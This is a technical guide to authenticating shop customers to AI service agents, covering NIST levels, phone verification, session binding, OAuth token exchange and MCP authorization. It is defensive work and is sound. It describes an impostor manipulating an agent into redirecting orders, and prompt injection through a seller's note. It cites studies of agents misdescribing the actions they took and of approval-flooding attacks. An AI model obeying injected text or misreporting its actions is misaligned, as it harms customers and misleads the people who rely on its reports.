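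For that change, the shop should use step-up authentication, which means asking for stronger proof before a riskier action. Being logged in isn't enough, since someone may have picked up Dana's unlocked phone. The agent also shouldn't have a tool that makes the change, but it can send her to a separate page where the login system handles the whole process.

Even reading an order's status needs some protection, since a thief could use it to learn when a parcel will be on the doorstep. A shop that sells medicines might require more evidence than the table lists, and one that sells birthday cards might reasonably require less. For any of these actions, the model can refuse a suspicious request or pass it to staff, but it can't lower the evidence required.

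| Action | Least evidence required | Who decides whether the evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| General question, such as delivery times | None | No identity decision; the model answers from public information |
| Order status | A login; by telephone, details that a comparison tool checks and a parcel label doesn't show | Software, which returns the status without the address or payment details |
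| Address change before shipping | A login to the account that owns the order, with a notice to the existing email or phone | Software; the model only collects the new address |
| Refund | A login for a refund to the original payment method; fresh, stronger proof for a new one | Software, with staff approval for a new payment method or a large sum |
| Change of login email | Fresh proof from something already tied to the account, such as a passkey or a registered device | The login system; the agent has no tool for this change |

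## Establishing identity outside the model, in chat and by telephone

A fixed check of name and postcode still lets in Dana's former flatmate. The shop needs to ask for something he doesn't have, and its options depend a good deal on whether Dana is using chat or the telephone.

### How strong is the evidence?

The July 2025 edition of NIST's guidelines sorts evidence into things a person knows, has or is, and calls each kind a factor. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a password and a PIN together count as one factor because they are the same kind of evidence. Every authenticator must also contain a secret, so a customer's postcode doesn't qualify.

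NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* set three grades:

- Level 1 needs one factor, such as a password or a code sent to a registered phone.
- Level 2 needs two different factors, such as a password and a code.
- Level 3 needs a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device, along with a second factor.

American federal agencies must use at least level 2 when they make personal information available online. A shop can follow the guidelines voluntarily, and they are a useful standard for comparison even if it accepts a lower level.

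Knowledge questions, such as the name of a first pet, don't qualify even for level 1. According to NIST's *Change Log*, an earlier edition dropped answers registered in advance because they were really passwords, often very weak ones. David Temoshok, the first-named author of the guidelines, told PYMNTS, a payments news site, that data breaches had made the underlying information "pretty much publicly available". He was talking about the earlier edition, but the breached information is still available.

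The current edition also restricts knowledge questions at enrolment, when a service first establishes who a new customer is. Verdocs' *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Enough for Remote Signing?* quotes an outright ban on using them to verify identity at that stage. A service may still use them as one of its fraud checks. Temoshok and colleagues add that knowing a Social Security number does not by itself count as evidence of identity.

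So a shop that lets telephone callers in on personal details alone accepts weaker evidence than NIST's lowest level.

| Method | What success proves | What an impostor would need | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat after login | The browser holds a session that someone opened with the account's password or passkey | The login, or a device left signed in | Almost none if she is already signed in |
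| Call from a logged-in app | The same, for the app | The login, or her unlocked phone | Having the app |
| Callback after an online check | Someone passed the check, and someone answered the registered phone | Whatever passes the check, and access to the phone that rings | Waiting for the call |
| One-time code to a registered phone | The caller has the code sent to that phone | The phone, control of its number, or someone who reads the code to him | Finding a message in the middle of a call |
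| Details that a tool compares | The caller knows the details | A parcel label, an old bill or a leaked list | Remembering the details, and repeating them if the software mishears |

### In chat: pass on the login session

For a customer who signs in before opening the chat, the procedure has four steps.

1. Dana signs in on the shop's ordinary login page, and the login system checks her password or passkey.
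2. The website opens a session and gives her browser a session secret, a long random value that it usually keeps in a cookie.
3. When she sends a chat message, her browser sends the session secret with it to the agent's server.
4. The server looks up the secret, finds Dana's account and attaches that account to the conversation. It then gives the model her message without the secret.

The server has to do the lookup itself. If the chat page sent an account number, the server would rely on a value that anybody can edit in their browser.

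If Dana opens the chat before signing in, the agent can still answer general questions. When she needs something from her account, the chat window shows a login button, and the server attaches her account to the conversation after she signs in. She shouldn't type her password into the chat, since that would expose it to the model and probably leave it in the transcript.

A login also becomes weaker evidence of identity as the session ages, because somebody else may have picked up the phone or sat down at the laptop. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* accepts a browser cookie for keeping a session going, but not as a fresh authentication. At level 1, it recommends a new login after at most 30 days. At level 2, it recommends one after 24 hours, or after an hour without activity.

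The login itself may be weak. A fake copy of the shop's website can collect Dana's password and one-time code, and pass the code on to the real site before it expires. A passkey, which is a cryptographic key held by her device, prevents this. The device will use the key only with the website it was made for, so the fake site gets nothing it can reuse. NIST calls this phishing resistance and requires services at level 2 to offer at least one phishing-resistant option. If the shop uses passwords with no second factor, NIST wants them to be at least 15 characters long.

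### By telephone: four ways to authenticate

A telephone call starts with much less evidence of identity than a chat. Draffin (2025), in *May I ask who's calling?*, points out that speech recognition struggles with long identifiers, that callers are often driving or cooking, and that an impostor can fake the displayed number. A familiar number is therefore only a hint. NIST treats risk signals in general the same way. An unexpected location may justify extra checks, but an expected one never replaces an authentication factor.

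Recognising the customer's voice isn't a way out either, because NIST forbids voice comparison for authentication.

Draffin works on security at Decagon, a company that sells voice agents. He rates the common authentication methods for security and inconvenience. The ratings are his judgement, not measurements, but they are useful because he has to make these methods work on real calls.

When Dana is logged in to the shop's app and presses its call button, the app's server already knows her account and can attach it to the call before the agent picks up. She doesn't have to spell anything, and the evidence of her identity is as good as her login. If the app requires two factors, this is probably the easiest way to reach level 2 by telephone. The shop needs an app and a telephone system that can carry the account information, and Draffin says that many companies don't have the infrastructure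 yet. Some customers will always dial the number on the website instead.

In a **callback**, a customer passes a check online, perhaps by entering a code, and the shop then rings her. The system should ring the number already on her account. If she could type in any number, answering the call would prove nothing beyond the online check. A callback without an online check is weaker still, because anyone who answers her phone would pass, and an impostor may have forwarded her calls to another phone.

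To verify a caller with a one-time code, the software sends a code to the phone registered to the account the caller has identified. The caller reads the code aloud or enters it, and the software compares it with the one it sent, so the model never needs access to the correct code.

NIST requires the code to be random and at least six digits long, to expire within 10 minutes, and to work only once. Asking for a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts, or an impostor could keep guessing indefinitely. NIST also treats changing the registered number as adding a new authenticator, which has its own safeguards. Without that rule, an impostor could talk the agent into changing the number and then receive the code.

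A texted code is one authentication factor, and asking for a postcode as well doesn't add a second. NIST also classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", the only method it currently puts in that category. A service that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, tell customers about the risks and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, the service should consider whether the number has recently moved to another SIM card or network. Customers who no longer have any registered device need an account recovery process instead.

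Draffin and NIST disagree about email. Draffin rates an emailed code or link as medium security and a code texted to the number the customer is calling from as low. NIST doesn't allow email for this purpose, although it permits emailed codes for account recovery. Part of the disagreement may come from where the text goes. The number someone is calling from may not be the one on Dana's account, so an impostor could receive the code on their own phone. The shop can fix this by always texting the registered number.

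It can't so easily avoid making an honest Dana read her code to a voice claiming to be the shop. A fraudster who rings her will make the same claim and ask for the same code. NIST doesn't count one-time codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session Dana meant to use it in.

Instead of a code, the shop can send a notification through its app. Draffin gives this method his highest security rating, but in his version the customer only taps to confirm. NIST no longer accepts a tap alone, since people who receive repeated prompts may approve one just to make them stop. Some secret has to pass between the call and the device. For example, the agent could read out a six-digit number for Dana to type into the app. She then has no code to give away, though someone could still persuade her to type in a number from a call that isn't hers.

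**Details that a tool compares** are the easiest check for the caller but the weakest proof of identity. Draffin rates a combination of details as medium security and a single basic detail, such as a name, as low. Among individual details, he rates a numeric order number high because it is hard to guess and easy to say aloud. That rating depends on where the shop prints the number. If order number 4471 appears on the outside of Dana's parcel, it is no better proof of identity than her postcode.

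Draffin also compares ways of collecting the caller's details. A reply by text message is more reliable than speech, and he considers it little trouble for the caller. Keying in digits is more trouble, but the digits can go straight to the verification tool without passing through the model, an advantage he doesn't discuss.

### Rules for the verification tool

Both codes and personal details need a tool to compare the caller's answers with the right ones. It should work like this:

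1. The model passes the tool the caller's answers. The server, not the model, supplies the identifier of the conversation.
2. The tool checks whether there are any attempts left. It should count failures by account and by source, as well as within the call.
3. It compares all the answers with the record.
4. If any answer is wrong, it adds one to the count and returns only that verification failed. It may also return the number of attempts remaining.
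5. If all the answers are right, it writes the account, the method and the time to the server's record of the conversation, then returns success.

The tool reports only that the check failed, never which detail was wrong. Suppose Dana's former flatmate has narrowed her new postcode down to three possibilities and her phone number to four, which makes twelve combinations. If the tool locks after three failed attempts, he has a 25% chance of getting in.

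If the tool reveals which detail was wrong, he can keep the right one and change only the other. Three attempts are always enough to find the postcode and are enough to find the phone number three times out of four, so his chance of getting in rises to 75%. In general, if one detail has *a* possible values and the other has *b*, the hint reduces the maximum number of attempts he needs from *a* × *b* to the larger of *a* and *b*.

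Temoshok and colleagues set a similar rule for enrolment, where a service must stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were accurate. The tool should also give the same answer when an account doesn't exist as when the details are wrong, so that a stranger can't use it to find out which account numbers are real.

Returning the number of remaining attempts seems a fair compromise. An impostor could count the attempts himself, and an honest customer with one left may decide to find the bill before trying again.

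The account tools check the server's record on every call, so they are unaffected if the model wrongly outputs that Dana is verified. Storing the verification method lets later checks distinguish a caller who gave a postcode from one who used a passkey. The record also needs an expiry time, as Abbas and Xu recommend for any stored identity.

### A worked example: VAmoS Energy

Rory, the utility's billing agent in VAmoS Energy, uses a tool much like this one. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a caller asks whether paperless billing is on, then asks Rory to enable it.

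The caller gives an account number, a full name and a third detail, here the amount of the last bill. The tool compares them with the records in the billing and payment arrangement systems. If the caller misremembers the amount, the tool reports to Rory only that the details don't match and that two of the three attempts remain.

Once the details match and the account tools unlock, Rory reads out the current setting and the email address on file, waits for the caller to confirm the address, and switches on paperless billing.

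The third detail, which Meyer and colleagues call a "second factor", isn't one in NIST's terms, because all three details are things the caller knows. Anyone holding an old bill may well have everything the tool requires. The design is good for comparing weak evidence.

The researchers ran the benchmark in September 2026 on fourteen voice systems, each of which attempted 100 tasks three times. Of the 4,200 calls, 3,635 received a verdict that counted. Agents followed the access rule in 99.0% of those calls but made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8%.

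The 99.0% measures how often the agent followed the rule, not how often it authenticated customers successfully. An agent that never manages to verify an honest customer can still follow the rule, and the locked tools make the rule hard to break. In the remaining 1%, about 36 calls, presumably the agent tried a locked tool or made something up, or the grader was wrong.

An authentication success rate would require both the number of honest callers the system verified and the number of impostors it turned away. Meyer and colleagues report neither. All 100 tasks are meant to end with the agent resolving the caller's requests, so apparently none of the callers are impostors.

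The gap between the two percentages comes from the 44.4% of judged calls in which the agent respected the access rule but still got the account changes wrong. Some of those callers may never have got through verification. In other calls, the agent made ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting a change the caller had confirmed because the caller had moved on to the next request. Locking the tools protects the account from strangers, but it doesn't make the agent better at handling requests.

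With Rory's lenient name matching, 336 successful calls depended on a sound-alike match. That is about three in ten of the roughly 1,140 calls that succeeded before the researchers removed any for faults in the benchmark. If exact spelling had been required, those honest callers would have failed verification, at least on that attempt. Leniency may be the right choice on a bad line, but the name then adds very little evidence, so verification has to rely more on the other details.

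All the authors work for Veris AI, which built the simulator and sells simulated testing, so the company has an interest in showing that agents need it. The authors also connected the fourteen systems to the simulator themselves. In their favour, they published the code for the fourteen agents and removed passing calls as well as failing ones when the benchmark was at fault. The access figure seems believable, mainly because the software enforces most of the rule. The 54.8% depends more on how well they connected each system, and it would be good for somebody else to repeat it.

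### Step-up authentication: ask again before a risky action

NIST describes step-up authentication as raising a session from one assurance level to a higher one. Dana might log in with a password to check on her lamp, then use a passkey to have a refund sent to a new card.

The software should decide when to ask, using the proposed tool call and the server's record of how the caller authenticated. Good triggers include:

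- a new destination for money or goods;
- a change to an email address, phone number or login method;
- a refund above a set amount, counting all the refunds in the conversation together;
- a warning sign, such as a recent SIM change;
- a login that is too old for the action.

Draffin recommends that the agent start the call with very little access and receive a new, narrowly limited credential each time the customer provides stronger proof of identity. He contrasts this with the common practice of giving the agent one broad credential for everything. Issuing credentials in stages also lets an auditor see what the agent was allowed to do at any point in the call and why.

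Stronger proof of identity still doesn't show what Dana has agreed to. Suppose the shop texts her a six-digit code before a refund, without stating the amount or the card. She reads it out, thinking she is approving £60 to her own new card, but the same code could also approve a £600 refund to somebody else's.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that the software then runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which link an authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

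For Dana's refund, the procedure would be:

1. The model proposes a refund of £60 to a card ending in 8812.
2. The gate stores the proposed call without running it.
3. Software outside the model writes the approval request from the stored call and sends it to Dana's registered device.
4. Dana reads the amount and the card number, then approves with her passkey.
5. The software runs the stored call once. Any change to it needs a new approval.

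If Dana has no app, a text message can do some of this by stating that the code approves a £60 refund to the card ending in 8812. Someone trying to trick her into reading out the code then has to give her a reason to disregard that statement.

Asking for confirmation in the chat wouldn't stop an impostor. Kodathala and colleagues recount a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Someone other than the owner had requested the reset and gave both confirmations.

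The model shouldn't write the approval request either, since it may describe the action wrongly even without an attack. In VAmoS Energy, the simulated callers said they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but Meyer and colleagues found that 54.2% of those calls had failed. The callers heard that a payment was recorded but couldn't see what the tool had done.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the difference using 15 current language models as the approvers. The models caught 30% of the attacks when the agent wrote the description and 98% when separate software wrote it from the actual call. With the software's descriptions, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how many of a shop's customers would read the message before approving it. It does show that a careful reader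 has little chance of noticing a problem without an accurate description.

In their experiments, using a second device made no measurable difference compared with an approval screen that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. A shop still has reason to keep the registered device, because their agents worked for the person giving the approval, whereas a shop's agent may be talking to an impostor. The device brings the real Dana into the decision.

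Too many approval requests can undo the benefit. Attacks that flooded a simulated human approver with requests succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time, even with the researchers' own design. The shop should limit how many approvals one conversation can request, and stop sending them after Dana has refused a few.

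## Binding the session and limiting tools to one account

Once the caller has authenticated, the server has a record of whose account to use. Session binding ties the conversation to that account, so every tool call runs for that account only. Without it, a shop can check its callers carefully at the start and still let the model name a different customer in the next tool call.

### The address-change tool before and after

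Dana's account number is C-318, and the impostor has an ordinary account of his own, C-902. A developer's first version of the address tool might look like this:

```
change_address(customer_id, order_id, new_address):    # the model fills in all three
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.owner != customer_id:      return "No such order"
    if order.shipped:                   return "Already shipped"
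    order.address = new_address
```

The developer included an ownership check, but the model supplies the customer ID, so the check confirms only that the model named the order's real owner, not that the caller is that person.

The bound version has no customer ID for the model to fill in:

```
change_address(order_id, new_address):                 # the model fills in these two
    session = find_session(conversation_id)            # the server fills in this one
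    if session is missing or expired:   return "Login required"
    order = find_order(order_id, owner = session.account)
    if order is missing:                return "No such order"
    if order.shipped:                   return "Already shipped"
    order.address = new_address
```

Suppose the impostor now signs in to his own account, tells the model he is Dana, gives her name and postcode, and asks it to send order 4471 to his address. Suppose also that the model accepts these claims.

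| Step | First version | Bound version |
|---|---|---|
| The model looks for the customer | A lookup tool returns C-318 for Dana's name and postcode | The model has no such tool |
| The model proposes a call | Account C-318, order 4471, his address | Order 4471, his address |
| The tool determines the account | C-318, from the model's call | C-902, from the login |
| The tool checks ownership | C-318 owns order 4471, so the call goes ahead | C-902 has no order 4471, so the tool returns "No such order" |
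| Result | The impostor gets the lamp | Dana gets the lamp |

If the impostor hasn't logged in, the bound version only asks him to log in. The model makes the same mistake in both versions. In the earlier calculation, an impostor who found a wording that always fooled the model could get into thousands of accounts, but with bound tools the same wording gets him into only his own.

### Building the binding

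The agent's server should create the conversation identifier itself and keep the session record where only the login system or the verification tool can write to it. If the model could write to the record, the shop would again be storing the model's judgement of who the caller is.

The developer then removes the customer identifier from every tool, including those that only read data. An email address or phone number counts as a customer identifier if a tool uses it to find an account. Suppose the shop binds the address tool but keeps one that fetches any customer by name and postcode. The impostor can no longer redirect the lamp, but he can still find out Dana's phone number. An auditor can look for remaining identifiers without running any conversations, by checking whether any tool's parameters could point to someone else's data.

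Rory's billing tools instead ignore any account number the model supplies after verification. This protects strangers' accounts, but if a caller asks to stop paperless billing on his mother's account, the tool could stop it on his own account. A tool that still accepts an account number should therefore return an error when the number doesn't match the session. A tool without that parameter can include the account it changed in its result, so that the model can check it against the request.

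Some logins cover several accounts, such as a personal one and a business one. The server can give the model a list of those accounts and check the model's choice against it.

The model still has to specify the order, because Dana may have several, and the tool must check that the order belongs to her account. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) recommends checking an identifier together with the caller's credentials on every call, because identifiers end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of other agents. He compares these identifiers to Google document IDs, which appear in web addresses and browser histories. Knowing the ID doesn't let a stranger open the document, because Google checks who has access.

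Long random order numbers are harder to guess, but they don't replace the ownership check. Random identifiers matter most when there is no login to check against, as with the shopping basket of a visitor who hasn't signed in, because anyone who has the basket's identifier can use the basket. For that case Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. At a thousand guesses a second, a program can try every four-digit order number in ten seconds but would need about 10²⁸ years to try every 128-bit identifier.

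The tool has to check that every object in a call belongs to the session's account. A refund tool that checks the order but not the saved card could refund Dana's lamp to somebody else's card.

The bound tool looks for the order among the caller's own orders before it checks whether the order has shipped. If it checked shipping first, the impostor could learn that order 4471 had left the warehouse. The tool also gives him the same answer whether order 4471 belongs to Dana or doesn't exist. Alexander recommends specific error messages for expired identifiers, since the model can recover from "this basket has expired" more easily than from "invalid argument". The tool can follow this advice as long as it checks ownership first.

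### Repeating the limit in the database

As developers add tools, someone will eventually forget to restrict a new one to the account owner's records. The database or order service should therefore also enforce this restriction.

OWASP recommends setting database permissions for the identity that a tool uses to connect. In its example, a tool that recommends products can only read the products table. Table permissions help less with orders, because one table holds every customer's orders. Many databases can also restrict a connection to the rows that belong to one customer. If the sixteenth tool then requests order 4471 for the impostor without specifying an owner, the database returns nothing.

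The second limit is only partly independent of the first if the tool's own code passes the customer's account to the database, because a bug that passes the wrong account would defeat both. It is safer for the order service to get the account from something the tool can't alter, such as a signed token.

### Tokens, scopes and token exchange

In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens, which are credentials that a program sends with its requests. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives a rough division of work in which the authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted, while the service that receives the token checks that it is valid there and applies its own rules.

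A token for Dana's address change could contain the following. The scope name and the account number are made up, but the field names are standard.

| Field | Content | What the order service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Account C-318 | This account owns the order |
| `act` (actor) | The shop's service agent | The agent may act for customers |
| `aud` (audience) | The order service | The token is meant for this service |
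| `scope` | `orders.address` | The token covers address changes |
| `exp` (expiry) | Five minutes after issue | The token is still valid |

The authorization server signs the token, so the order service would detect a changed account number.

A token's scope specifies a kind of action, and its subject identifies the customer. A token with the scope `orders.address` and no subject would only partly enforce least privilege, because its holder couldn't issue refunds but could redirect any order in the shop. The order service needs to check both the scope and the subject.

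Dana's login produces a token for the agent's server, not for the order service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, describes how to swap one for the other. In the procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) set out there, the address change would go like this:

1. The model proposes the address change.
2. The agent's server sends Dana's token to the authorization server as the "subject token". It can add an "actor token" that identifies the agent, and it asks for `orders.address` at the order service.
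3. The authorization server validates the tokens, decides whether its policy allows the exchange, and issues a new, narrower token.
4. The agent's server calls the order service with the new token.
5. The order service checks the fields in the table and runs the change.

The model never needs to see a token. If it did, a caller might get it to repeat one.

Jones and colleagues distinguish two kinds of token the exchange can produce. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Dana, so the order service can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers. With delegation, the token identifies both Dana and the agent acting for her. Delegation suits a service agent better because the shop can tell from its logs whether Dana or the agent changed the address, and it can allow the agent less than it allows Dana.

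The standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a delegation token, and products represent the actor differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format, with `sub` for the person, `act.sub` for whoever is exercising the person's authority, and `client_id` for the registered application. The proposal is one person's draft and not yet a standard, so a shop that buys its login and order systems from different companies should test that both represent the actor the same way.

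In token exchange, a request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. If the agent requests `read` and `write` at both the order service and the payment service, the token carries four rights, including writing to the payment service, even if the developer only wanted the agent to read payments and change orders. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

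Renewing Dana's original token also doesn't extend the new one, and ending her session doesn't necessarily cancel it, since Jones and colleagues leave revocation to each implementation. If the new token expires after five minutes, it can outlast Dana's logout by five minutes at most, but one that lasts a day could still be used to move her orders the next morning.

A telephone caller who gives details to a verification tool has no OAuth login, but the shop's authorization server can still issue a token once the check succeeds. The token would have fewer scopes because the evidence of identity is weaker than a login, perhaps only permission to read an order's status.

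### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Many agents use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which the agent's software sends each tool call to an MCP server that runs the tool. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP project aims to publish the next one on 30 March 2027.

A shop can't assume that an MCP server checks anyone's identity. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment, so all customers may well share one credential.

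If an HTTP server follows the authorization rules, the agent's software must send a token with every request. The server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the MCP server from forwarding that token to the systems behind it, so the MCP server needs a separate token to call the order service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a forwarded token can create a confused deputy, because the next service may trust a token not meant for it.

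The specification leaves open how the MCP server should obtain the second token. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) claims that most production systems still use improvised solutions, though this seems to be its author's impression and not a count. Token exchange is well suited to this. As Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, none of this technology is new, so a shop that already runs OAuth for its website can probably reuse most of it.

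When a token lacks a scope, the MCP server should refuse the call and name the scope required. The agent's software can then request a wider token, which the specification calls step-up authorization. This differs from step-up authentication, because a wider token doesn't show that Dana is still at the keyboard unless the authorization server makes her authenticate again before issuing it.

The specification also recommends that the new request include the scopes the software already had, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. Permissions therefore accumulate over a long conversation. By the time Dana has changed an address and asked for a refund, one token may cover both actions. A shop that controls its own agent can instead request a separate short-lived token for each risky action.

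The July version removed MCP's own sessions, which were never login sessions. Alexander, who wrote the proposal to remove them, found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open for as long as they ran. So a developer who stored the customer's account in a session could not have known how many conversations would share that session.

Without sessions, a tool that needs to keep something between calls returns an identifier, such as `basket_id`, which the model passes back later. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) say this works better than hidden session state. Letting the model pass this identifier is compatible with taking other identifiers away from it, because the server can check who owns a basket, as it can with an order.

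That check needs a token for each customer. If the agent connects to the MCP server with one credential for the whole shop, every basket belongs to "the shop's agent", so the ownership check succeeds for everyone. Listing calls have a related problem. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote in their release candidate announcement that they had dropped a call for listing tasks because servers couldn't safely limit the list without sessions.

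An MCP server may also offer different tools to different users, based on the credentials in the request. The shop can therefore hide the account tools until the caller has logged in. The server should still check each call, since an old list of tools can remain in the conversation.

### Where bindings usually break

The most basic mistake is to give the agent one service account that can access every customer's records. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran their agents on shared API keys. The survey covers company agents in general, so the share among customer service agents could be quite different. If an old order system accepts only one shared key, the shop can put a small service in front of it that holds the key, reads the customer's identity from the token and limits every request to that customer's records. The agent's server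 then doesn't hold the shared key and can't misuse it.

A less obvious fault occurs when the server puts the right customer ID into the model's instructions and relies on the model to copy it into each tool call. The tool then takes the account from the model, so a caller who gets the model to write C-318 instead of C-902 can reach another customer's account. In a demonstration this looks just like session binding, because the model nearly always copies the ID correctly. An auditor can detect the fault by checking the tool's parameters for a customer ID, or by altering the ID in a proposed call and seeing whether the result changes.

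The login can also change while the chat window stays open. Suppose Dana's flatmate checks his order on a shared laptop and logs out, and Dana then logs in. If the old conversation continues, the tools switch to Dana's account, but the model still has the flatmate's address and orders in its context. It could tell her about them or send her lamp to his address. Whenever the account changes, the server should close the conversation, discard any calls waiting for approval and start again with an empty transcript.

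Signing in for the first time is different, since a visitor's general questions contain nobody's account data. The shop can let that conversation continue.

Stale sessions are common because chat software saves transcripts. Dana may reopen yesterday's chat, where both she and the model can see a message confirming that she is logged in. The tool should ignore that message and check the live session record on each call. This check also covers work that finishes late, such as an address change the model proposed just before Dana logged out.

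Caching can also undo the binding. If the software saves Dana's answer to "latest order" for reuse and files it under the question alone, the next customer to ask may get her answer. The saved copy must also include the account it belongs to. The current MCP version has a field that marks whether the software may share lists and stored documents between users, but the field doesn't cover the results of ordinary tool calls.

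### Handing the conversation to another agent

A shop may use one agent for deliveries and another for refunds. When Dana asks the delivery agent for a refund, it passes the conversation to the refund agent with a short summary: "Dana is verified and wants a refund for order 4471." If the refund agent relies on that summary, the shop is back to verifying callers by a model's judgement, and the refund agent never saw the evidence.

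Summaries also lose caveats. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, September 2026) tested mainly small language models and reported that most of them approved risky actions more often when a handoff kept a claim of authorization but dropped the warning that nobody had verified it.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured a wider version of the problem in simulated identity and money-laundering checks at a bank. They compared a single agent, a chain of three agents, and a coordinator that assigned work to other agents. In the last two arrangements, each agent received only a written summary from the one before. They counted how often a fact that mattered under the bank's rules was missing after two handoffs.

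| Model | Single agent | Chain of three | Coordinator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 facts lost | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The single agent had no handoffs, so it couldn't lose facts in this sense. The last agent failed to act on warning signs that had been lost, and raised needless alarms when the missing fact would have cleared the customer.

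Both models are old, the counts are small, and the agents handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish. The much better result for gpt-4.1-mini suggests that a current model would lose even fewer facts. Better summaries don't solve the identity problem, though, because even a perfect summary would only repeat what the first agent concluded.

The shop can keep identity out of the summary. The delivery agent's software passes the conversation identifier to the refund agent's software, and the refund agent's tools use it to look up the same session record, which contains the account, the authentication method and the time. If the record shows only a password login and the refund needs stronger proof, the gate requires Dana to provide it, whatever the summary contains. The refund agent still uses the summary to learn what Dana wants, so she doesn't have to explain it twice.

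Each handoff should also narrow the permissions. The refund agent needs a token for refunds, not a copy of the delivery agent's token. Otsuka and colleagues write that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no settled way to verify a longer chain, particularly across organizations. A shop that runs both agents can largely avoid this problem, because its own authorization server can issue a fresh token for each of them. If the second agent belongs to the courier, the problem is harder, and the shop may do better to send the courier a single request about one parcel than to give the courier's agent access to Dana's account.

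The software should also record which agent made each call, as Li and Wang did in their test environment instead of relying on the agents' own reports. The shop will need that record if a refund turns out to be wrong.

### What binding cannot stop

Binding keeps one customer's conversation out of another customer's account, but the agent can still make mistakes within the correct account. If Dana has ordered two lamps and wants only one sent to her new address, the agent may redirect the other one. Both orders belong to her, so every ownership check succeeds. Asking her to confirm the order and the address first would probably catch the mistake.

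Binding tools to one account limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a third-party seller adds a note to a customer's order, and the model treats the note as an instruction. The model can't touch other customers' accounts, but it can still cancel this customer's orders or do anything else the tools allow on her account.

Binding a session to one account doesn't show that the customer is entitled to what she asks for. Dana can log in with a passkey, name her own order and claim a refund for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition. The order service can confirm that the lamp was hers, but it needs separate rules to decide whether the shop owes her a refund.

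Binding also doesn't establish who is using an open session. If Dana left herself logged in on a tablet in the old flat, her former flatmate can pick it up and ask for order 4471 to go to his address. The session and the order both belong to C-318 and the token is valid, so the lamp goes to him. An idle limit or a request for fresh proof might have stopped him, and a notice to Dana's phone would at least give her time to change the address back. The shop should also let her end every open session from her own device. When she does, the server deletes the session records, and any tokens already issued from them expire within a few minutes.

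## Checking the rules that a login cannot settle

After Dana logs in and asks for a refund on her lamp, the shop still has to decide whether it owes her the money. Its policy might allow returns for 30 days, require her agreement before any change to an order, and make exceptions after a death in the family.

The right way to enforce each rule depends on what evidence could show whether it has been met. The shop's database holds the purchase date. Software can record Dana's consent when she gives it, but nothing in the shop's systems shows whether her father has died.

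| What settles the rule | Examples | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| A record the business holds | Purchase date, fare class, order status, original payment method | Code, which reads the record at every tool call |
| An act by the customer | Consent to a change, choice of a refund method | The customer, through an approval that software records and checks |
| Nothing the business holds | A bereavement, an emergency | A member of staff, or the model within a small limit that code enforces |

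A gate can apply a policy by having a second model compare each proposed tool call with the written policy, or by having code test the call against rules compiled from the policy beforehand.

### A second model reviews each action

In March 2026, *The Verifier Tax* tested model reviewers on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. It used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

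- The agent works alone, and every tool call runs immediately.
- The model first plans, then proposes a call, then reviews the call against general instructions.
- The design is the same, but the reviewer's prompt also contains the airline's or shop's rules.

One model played all the roles in a given run. Each model attempted 165 tasks three times in each design, which makes 2,970 conversations.

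When the reviewer rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call ran anyway.

The researchers counted a success as compliant only if the agent broke none of the rules they audited. These rules required it to verify identity before changing anything, get explicit confirmation for irreversible actions, and use no made-up identifiers. The table compares the agent working alone to the agent working with the reviewer that had the rules.

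| Model and tasks | Success, alone | Success, reviewed | Compliant success, alone | Compliant success, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Reviewing made little difference. The best compliant result in any setting was 5.3%, which GLM-4-9B achieved on the airline tasks with the reviewer that lacked the rules.

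Yet the reviewer stopped 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on the shop tasks. The paper's introduction describes the 94% as a share of conversations, but its results section measures it by proposal. An agent whose bad proposal was stopped three times and then ran would therefore add three catches to the figure.

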